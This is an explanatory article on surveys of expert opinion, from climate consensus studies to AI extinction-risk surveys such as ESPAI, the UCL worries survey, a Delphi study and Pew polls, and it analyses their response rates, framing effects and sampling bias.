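The starting figure of a third doesn't measure opinion among scientists in general, because it depends on which petitions existed and which ones the researchers collected. One energetic organiser could have changed it. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never signed anything. In a response to critics on RealClimate, Anderegg and his colleagues conceded that expert opinion on climate is far more complex than two camps. If journals unfairly rejected sceptical papers, as some sceptics claim, the sceptics would have short publication lists however good their work was.

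*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, a later study of the same kind, began with 386 prominent climate contrarians and found that 224 of them had articles in a large database of scientific journals. It compared those 224 with 224 mainstream scientists, who had published 3.8 times as many articles. The comparison exaggerates the typical difference, because the mainstream group was the most-cited scientists on its list, while the contrarian group included everyone with at least one publication.

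### Why agreement rises with expertise

The surveys and the comparison of signatories found an *expertise gradient*, meaning that agreement rises as people specialise more closely in the subject. The obvious explanation is that the people who know the evidence best find it convincing. If so, a petition against the consensus signed by thousands of physicists and engineers is weak evidence of a real dispute, because the doubt is mostly among people who don't work on the question.

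But the gradient could also come from selection, so while it can show where the doubters are, it can't show whether the specialists are right. Tol observed that researchers who believe in man-made warming are more likely to study its effects. Similarly, people who publish on horoscopes presumably believe in them far more often than astronomers do, because hardly anyone devotes a career to horoscopes without believing in them first.

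Track records and changes in opinion over time can help separate the two explanations. Climate scientists' temperature projections have mostly matched later measurements, while astrologers have no such record. SciTechDaily reports that agreement among meteorologists rose from 64% in Doran and Zimmerman's survey to 91% in the one by Myers and colleagues. This rise can't easily be explained by convinced people choosing climate research, because these respondents still called themselves meteorologists. However, the two surveys questioned different people, so some of the rise may come from a younger generation replacing an older one. A better test would follow the same students from before they chose a speciality. Selection is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the similar pattern Field found among AI experts, because forecasts of extinction have no track record.

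### A median probability is not a level of agreement

The 97% figure from the climate studies is the share of scientists who accept a claim about the cause of something already observed. Surveys about AI usually ask each expert for the probability of an event that has never happened, and then report the median. A median of 5% is the middle answer. It doesn't mean that 5% of experts expect extinction or that experts agree on 5%.

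Imagine three fields, each with 90 experts who estimate the chance of a disaster:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Share who say 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 say 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 85 say 0%, 5 say 90% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| 44 say 0%, 2 say 5%, 44 say 50% | 5% | 25% | 51% |

If all 90 people put the chance of disaster at 5%, there is a consensus that the danger is real but disaster is unlikely, much as surgeons might agree that an operation kills one patient in twenty. If five people say 90% and the other 85 say zero, the mean is also 5%, but nobody thinks the chance is 5%. A small group expects disaster and the rest see no danger, so at least one side is badly wrong.

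Multiplying the mean by the expected damage gives the same result for these two fields, but an official with time to learn more would be mistaken to treat them alike. In the divided field, it would be well worth asking the five what they know that the others don't, or what they have misunderstood. Interviewing more experts in the united field would probably just produce more answers of 5%.

The median can also mislead. In the last row of the table it is 5%, although only two people gave that answer and nearly half of the field thinks the disaster is as likely as not. A survey therefore has to include the spread of its answers. It can also include the share of experts above some threshold, such as 10%. That measure is more like the climate figures, but the result depends on the threshold.

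Counting abstracts would work even worse for AI, because most AI papers don't mention extinction. Lynas and colleagues could reasonably treat silence as agreement because other evidence had already established what climate scientists thought. There is no established view on AI and extinction, so silence would count as support for whichever view the researcher took as the default. Publication counts are also a doubtful measure of expertise on AI risk, because someone can write hundreds of papers on making AI more capable without studying how it might go wrong.

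### Attempts at a collective judgement on AI

Experts can in principle reach a consensus about a probability. Those who write the UN climate panel's reports meet repeatedly to work through their differences, and they use standard terms tied to numerical ranges to express the remaining uncertainty. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found no established process of this kind for AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, create one.

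The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, had 96 expert contributors for its first full edition in 2025, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Bommasani calls it the best available synthesis of the evidence, but says it doesn't try to bring experts to agreement. The 2026 edition reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI systems. A synthesis can describe such a disagreement fairly, but it can't establish how many experts hold each view.

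In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and questioned them from September to November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be unusually worried.

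The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. On average, they gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe if companies and governments took no additional measures, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic" safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would therefore qualify without killing anyone, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

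Saeri and colleagues used a strict definition of consensus, but only for questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Experts answered these on a five-point scale, and the study counted them as agreeing if more than 60% chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. By this measure, they agreed on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic. The median can be at the top of the scale only if about half of the experts chose the top, which is already close to the 60% threshold, but it can be in the middle even if few experts chose the middle.

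For severity, each expert gave a whole distribution, and the researchers reported averages without setting a threshold for consensus. Most experts' overall estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, but they disagreed most about the worst outcomes, differing sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe. These differences were larger for risks without historical precedent, including dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

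The 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities had a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how precisely the study measured the average, not how closely the experts agreed. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so an interval this wide implies a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between one expert's answer and the average) of between 14 and 31 percentage points. Many of the experts must have been far from 21.5%, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons.

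## How are AI researchers surveyed about extinction, and can the results be trusted?

News reports of AI researchers seeing a 5% chance of human extinction are usually based on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since, so the latest known results are from 2023.

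Other researchers have run newer surveys. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. But ESPAI is still a common benchmark for opinion on extinction. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 AI models' answers to one ESPAI question with the answers people gave in 2023.

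### Finding and paying the respondents

A survey's *sampling frame* is the list from which it draws the people it invites. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, though 1,607 addresses didn't work.

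With this list, the organisers couldn't choose whom to count as an expert, and anyone can look up who published where. But few of the AI researchers on it study how AI might cause a catastrophe, and it leaves out company researchers who don't publish.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because Grace wanted to prevent people from accepting because they feared extinction or refusing because they thought the idea silly. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, since the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity.

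Grace and colleagues also tested whether payment would raise the response rate, offering $50 to a random 5% of the people on the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment worked out at nearly $190 an hour. Paying this much also helps reduce bias, because money attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject.

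After several reminders, 2,778 people had answered by 24 October 2023, which was 15% of those with working addresses. That is low compared with past election polls, but Grace cites an analysis suggesting that about 10% is normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had over 4,000 respondents but, according to Grace, a response rate of only 4%.

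### The questions and the answers

There were too many questions for anyone to answer them all, so each respondent saw a random selection. One of the extinction questions had only 655 answers, but most of the other respondents had answered a different version of it. Some readers saw the low number and wrongly concluded that the others had skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

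About half of the respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. The remaining quarter were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" rather than by AI advances in general.

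Everyone also answered a broader question. It asked them to assume that *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), has the most detailed results:

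| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A minority gave very high answers, which raised the means. In the first row, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Most respondents (68%) nevertheless thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to be good for humanity than bad. Nearly half of that 68% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

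The answers are not very consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the people who saw the loss-of-control version gave a higher median and a higher mean. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions, and with groups this large, a 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be luck. Presumably, naming a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks.

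### What a 15% response rate allows

We don't know what the 85% who didn't reply think. Suppose that exactly half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Those people make up 7.5% of everyone invited. From the replies alone, we can tell only that the share of all invited researchers who see a risk of 5% or more is between 7.5%, if none of the non-respondents would have said the same, and 92.5% (7.5% plus 85%), if all of them would have.

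Even the bottom of the range is informative, because more than 1,500 people who had recently published at leading AI venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace argues that one purpose of the survey is to check the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. These researchers' answers refute that assumption, regardless of the response rate or what everyone else thinks.

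The extremes are also very unlikely. The true share would be 7.5% only if every worried researcher replied and about 8% of the others did. If worried researchers sent half of the replies and were *r* times as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be 1/(1 + *r*), which is a third if they were twice as likely to reply and a quarter if they were three times as likely.

Nobody knows *r*, but other differences between respondents and non-respondents give some idea of its size. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, the largest difference they found. If worry affected replies as strongly as working in industry did, *r* would be about 1.6 and the true share about 38%. Worry could have a stronger effect, so this is only a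 rough guide.

Some differences in response rates probably made the survey's results too low. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

### Were the worried more likely to reply?

Of the people who answered any question, 95% finished the survey, so few unworried researchers can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace also worked out a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The corrected median would still be 5%.

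Bias could more easily come from the 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything, 15% of everyone who opened it. Grace points out that they could see at most three pages and that only the third mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. But if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Some of them surely left because they were busy, so the true effect must be smaller.

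Grace asked people why they had declined. The 2024 invitations, sent to tens of thousands of people, included a link for giving reasons, and 12 people used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. These responses are too few to estimate anything from, but they confirm that some researchers decline because of their opinions.

Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more eager to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, 53% of the other respondents did too.

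People who have sought out the topic can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at a Harvard University event answered nearly the same question as the first group in ESPAI, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, ESPAI's respondents were clearly not a self-selected group of this kind.

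Respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as respondents overall. People who have had at most a few conversations about the topic are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. This is the most useful check for bias, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that an influx of worried researchers pushed the median up to 5%.

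This check doesn't rule out every form of selection bias. Researchers who dislike all speculation about the distant future might be both less worried and less willing to take part, so they would also be missing from the group that had given the subject little thought. The check also doesn't show that the mean of 16.2% is accurate. If worried researchers were overrepresented, the mean would be too high even if the median were correct.

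### Is 5% a considered estimate?

The agreement between people who had thought about the subject and people who hadn't is reassuring about bias, but it raises doubts about what the estimates mean. Someone who ticks "I can't remember thinking about this" and then gives humanity a 5% chance of ruin is unlikely to be reporting the result of an analysis. For many respondents, 5% may just be a way of writing "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

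Grace also considers whether people might write 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. She replies that someone with such a small number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that it would be strange for 5% to mean almost nothing when so many other respondents gave 10% or 50%. This is a good argument against widespread slips with small numbers, but it is less convincing as evidence that respondents had a definite probability in mind at all. In another study, members of the public gave far lower answers when they were shown examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X".

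Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%. If their answers are better considered, the overall median may be too low. But as with Field's finding about familiarity with safety research, these respondents may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

### The critics and Grace's replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main criticisms soon after the 2023 results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that they were written from the perspective of people who already expected doom. Some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, an assumption that not every researcher accepts.

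Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She has since added that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before any mention of extinction.

Dietterich is right about the premise, but it can't explain the headline figure. The three direct questions about extinction didn't require any assumptions, and their mean answers were between 14% and 19%, compared with 9% for the question that contained the premise. One would expect the reverse, because AI is presumably more dangerous if it can outperform people at everything. The most likely reason is another framing effect, in which dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for the worst one.

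Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or a time frame. He thought such vague ideas were dangerous because they drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Grace replied that the various concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful.

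That reply doesn't address the question's vagueness, which is a real weakness. One respondent who writes 5% may be imagining an engineered virus, while another imagines people gradually handing over power to machines, and an official would need to respond very differently to each. But there is little reason to think that more detail would have lowered the answers, since the one version of the question that named a cause, loss of control, got the highest answers.

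The survey also covered present harms, which partly answers the criticism that they are neglected, but journalists who wrote only about the 5% left those results out. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 71% for worsening inequality.

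Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of venues. Grace had expanded the list from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, but still left out conferences on AI and ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. Grace has answered only indirectly, by saying that the six are widely considered the leading venues for machine learning or AI research in general.

Mitchell has a point about expertise, since people who study the harms of AI may have more to contribute on this subject than those who design faster training methods. But adding them to the survey would probably not have changed the median much. Lowering it below 5% on the question about extremely bad outcomes would have taken about 430 extra respondents, all answering below 5%. At a 15% response rate, that would mean inviting nearly 2,900 more people, all of whom thought the risk was small.

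Mitchell had been invited too but hadn't replied, because she generally ignores requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that other busy people did the same, leaving a sample of more junior researchers. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But 59% of those who took part gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. Time in the field made somewhat more difference. Among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, the figure was 48%.

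Finally, some researchers suspected that the sources of funding had influenced the survey's questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its supporters consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

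Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs about the risk varied more than people assumed, and that she had written a detailed case against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. She later said that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thought it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while secretly trying to create it.

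Funders could hardly have dictated the answers. Grace and colleagues registered their plan of analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so others can check the calculations. In 2022 Grace also sent invitations with different combinations of logos, some including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations she tried got early response rates of 8% or 9%, although she admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

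Funding is more likely to affect which surveys exist. An organisation concerned about extinction will pay for a survey that asks about it, while one concerned about discrimination might pay for questions about hiring software. This would make extinction more prominent in public debate without making any survey's results wrong.

### Extinction, or something similar

Grace herself concedes several limits. Respondents' predictions were inconsistent, as in the loss-of-control question. Elsewhere in the survey, asking the question differently doubled the expected wait for human-level AI. Opinions also varied so widely that most respondents must be far from the truth, though this doesn't show whether their combined estimate is accurate.

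A second limit, which affects nearly every headline about the survey, is that the direct questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nobody knows how respondents divided their answers between the two. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance that people will survive but permanently lose control of their future should answer 5%, and so should someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of the other outcome. Grace thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, because some mentioned other disasters in written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

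Combining the two is reasonable for measuring existential risk, which includes both. But it is a mistake to report the result as a 5% chance that everyone will die, or to compare it directly with a forecast of extinction alone. AI Impacts could easily fix this by giving a random group of respondents a version of the question that mentions only extinction.

Grace also accepts that she could do more to measure non-response bias. One idea is to offer some people much more than $50. If many more of them replied and their median was still 5%, the majority who didn't reply to the original survey would be much less of a concern. If their median was 1%, the published figure would be much too high. Either result would be more informative than another large survey with the same response rate.

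Dietterich also complains that most respondents don't analyse the risk carefully and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers, problems that better sampling wouldn't fix. He would prefer funders to pay for detailed assessments of each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks people should treat them as rough estimates and as a reason to study the danger properly. Like the defenders of forecasting tournaments, she adds that governments have to guess anyway.

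## Why do surveys of AI experts give such different answers?

Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys on AI risk arises because different people were answering different questions. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In a third, a group of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for a catastrophe similar to the one in ESPAI's question, and the audience at a public lecture gave a median of around 50%.

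### The greatest worry and the chance of extinction

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues described the results in a paper in March 2026. To find respondents, they collected 43,325 papers on AI and closely related subjects that had appeared on the online repository arXiv since 2020. They emailed a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question about worries.

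People answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories and put some answers in two or three of them. These are the four most common categories, followed by four that concern very powerful AI:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Careless or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) | 4.0% |
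| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not".

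That conclusion doesn't follow from the answers. A homeowner who sees a 1% chance of the house burning down in the next twenty years and a 90% chance of the roof leaking may well name the roof as the greatest worry and still pay for fire insurance. In the same way, a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fake videos, which are already common. Even if all 3,718 people had put the risk of extinction at 5%, only 3% of them could still have named it as their greatest worry.

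ESPAI's respondents showed the same pattern. Far more of them thought false information deserved serious concern than thought extinction was likely. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether people called a scenario concerning because it was likely or because it would be disastrous. The UCL question has the same ambiguity.

The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. An answer about losing control of AI could have been placed in any of the last four rows of the table, which add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total is a little lower because some answers count twice, and not everyone in those rows feared extinction. But O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories of misuse and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If they had also combined the worries about powerful AI, the contrast would have been less striking.

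Some answers about misuse may also reflect fears of catastrophe. Karanam notes that few people explained what kind of misuse they meant. A researcher who feared that terrorists would design a virus could therefore be in the same category as one who feared that students would cheat. Even so, about nine in ten answers fell outside the four categories about powerful AI. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers are most concerned about something other than powerful AI.

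Respondents' worries varied with their expectations about the technology. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI doesn't reliably make researchers want to slow down.

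O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for asking researchers to forecast. They think this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The UCL survey's open question did give people more freedom. 5% of its answers mentioned hype, a concern nobody could have raised through ESPAI's extinction questions. But the UCL team never asked for the probability of extinction, so its results can't show whether ESPAI's 5% estimate is too high.

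### One survey with two response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, while Katja Grace, in the FAQ from AI Impacts, gives it as 4%. They are describing different stages of the same survey:

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The last drop is presumably because the team used only completed surveys from people who had also ticked a consent box.

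Neither rate is quite comparable with ESPAI's 15%, which counts everybody who answered at least one question. Adding the 492 people who opened ESPAI and left without answering would raise its rate to about 18%, which is comparable with UCL's 7.6%. About 14% finished ESPAI, compared with UCL's 5.3%. On either measure, ESPAI's rate was a little more than twice UCL's, a smaller difference than comparing 15% with 4% would suggest.

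ESPAI's $50 payments probably account for some of this difference. The UCL team acknowledges that people interested in its questions were more likely to answer, but it did not report any comparison between respondents and non-respondents. That makes it harder to judge whether the 3% figure also applies to the 95% of invitees who did not respond.

Three publications use the same answers to the UCL survey, from June and July 2024. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) presented the first results a year before the paper, and Karanam wrote a separate article about respondents' worries. A reader who took these for three surveys would think that three groups of researchers had put extinction low on their lists.

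### Percentages and odds

Two surveys that ask for the probability of the same event can get very different results if people have to write their answers in different formats. An extreme example comes from Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk and also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then.

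In a follow-up survey, Karger and colleagues first showed graduates from the same group ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction. Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

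The experiment both showed people examples and changed the answer format, so it can't show which mattered more. The examples may have led people to think of very small numbers, while a box for a percentage may encourage them to give a whole number between 1 and 99. People also generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to convey that a disaster is very unlikely might therefore write 1% in one survey and 1 in a million in another. Karger and colleagues could have separated the two effects by showing some people the examples and then asking for percentages.

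If ESPAI's respondents reacted as the graduates did, their 5% would mean very little. Grace doubts that the experiment undermines ESPAI, for several reasons:

- She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and it is surprisingly large.
- Even if it is real, the answers in odds may be no more reliable than the answers in percentages.
- People who think about AI risk for a long time presumably come across other rare events along the way. If this lowered their estimates, the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject should have given the lowest numbers, but theirs were similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

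Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from the effect, but accept that the effect could still apply to some extent.

Grace's second reason is the most convincing. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction this century is 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning. It is hard to believe that the typical graduate had really concluded this, or had earlier concluded that the chance was 5%. More likely, most of them had no definite probability in mind and took a cue from the question. Grace's argument about people who have thought longer is weaker, since they may have been worried to begin with. AI Impacts could easily test the effect of the question's wording by giving the "1 in X" version to a random group of researchers in its next survey.

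Other differences in answer format also affect the results. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports on two surveys of American adults. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.) In the earlier survey, people chose from a scale of words, and an estimated 66% of the public thought AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction. In the later one, they gave a percentage for extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but probably not enough to explain why most people seemed to dismiss the danger in the first and at least half put it at 15% or higher in the second.

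### The same question for different people

Who answers a survey can matter as much as how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three groups' answers to the central claim of the CAIS statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In March 2026, 93% of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard agreed before the talk began. The dates differ, but a steady change in public opinion couldn't explain a fall from 70% to 40% and then a rise to 93%.

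Nate Soares gave the talk. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after. Only 10 of the 89 said they knew the arguments about AI and extinction at an expert level, and roughly half worked outside universities. Their median answer, in the 40–60% band, therefore isn't evidence of what AI experts think.

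People who had heard little about the subject had much the same estimates as those who had heard a lot, so studying the arguments can't be the only reason the estimates were high. It seems more likely that people who already found the danger plausible were keener to spend an evening hearing about it.

The question itself may have raised the numbers further. Soares and his co-author, the physicist Greg Kestin, took it from ESPAI but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out many of the ways governments might prevent a disaster. They also replaced ESPAI's blank box with seven bands, only two of them for answers below 20%. Someone with no firm opinion might have settled on the middle band, 40–60%.

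After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, while two of the 10 experts moved down and none moved up. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the arguments, and some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But a newcomer's original answer can't have been very settled if an hour could move it by twenty percentage points.

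### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

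The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the typical answer in ESPAI. This is unsurprising given who was invited, since people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of preventing it. The organisers warned of this selection bias when they published the results. A critic of the survey objected that the invitations had also favoured one school of thought within AI safety, which he or she guessed represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

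The leaders may still be right. They have presumably studied the danger more closely than most of ESPAI's respondents, and may know of problems that someone who designs image-recognition software has never considered.

Part of the gap between 5% and 25% may also come from the question, which didn't mention AI. Respondents could include risks such as nuclear war, and one wrote that most of their estimate came from such dangers. The leaders also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future in which people had deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many human values. Because the 25% figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and could include causes other than AI, it would be wrong to report it as the leaders' estimate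 of the chance of human extinction from AI.

### Hopes as well as fears

Some surveys get reassuring results by asking people to weigh the good against the bad. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults from the public, according to eWeek, a technology news site. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, the figures were 11% and 51%. Another news report, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), adds that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

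Experts could give these answers and still see as much danger as the public does. Suppose a researcher and a shopkeeper expect AI to do the same large amount of harm. If the researcher also expects it to cure diseases and the shopkeeper expects no benefit, the researcher may be more excited and the shopkeeper more concerned. Pew Research Center also warns that its expert results represent only the experts who responded.

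Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this problem by asking about risks and benefits separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them, along with members of the public, into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that the largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were also more likely than the public to be simply positive about AI (21% against 4%) and less likely to be sceptical (10% against 25%).

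The article appeared in October 2025, but its data are probably much older. Luye Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a study with almost the same title. Bao defended the dissertation in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The main finding reported there is that AI scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk, but the scientists saw more benefit.

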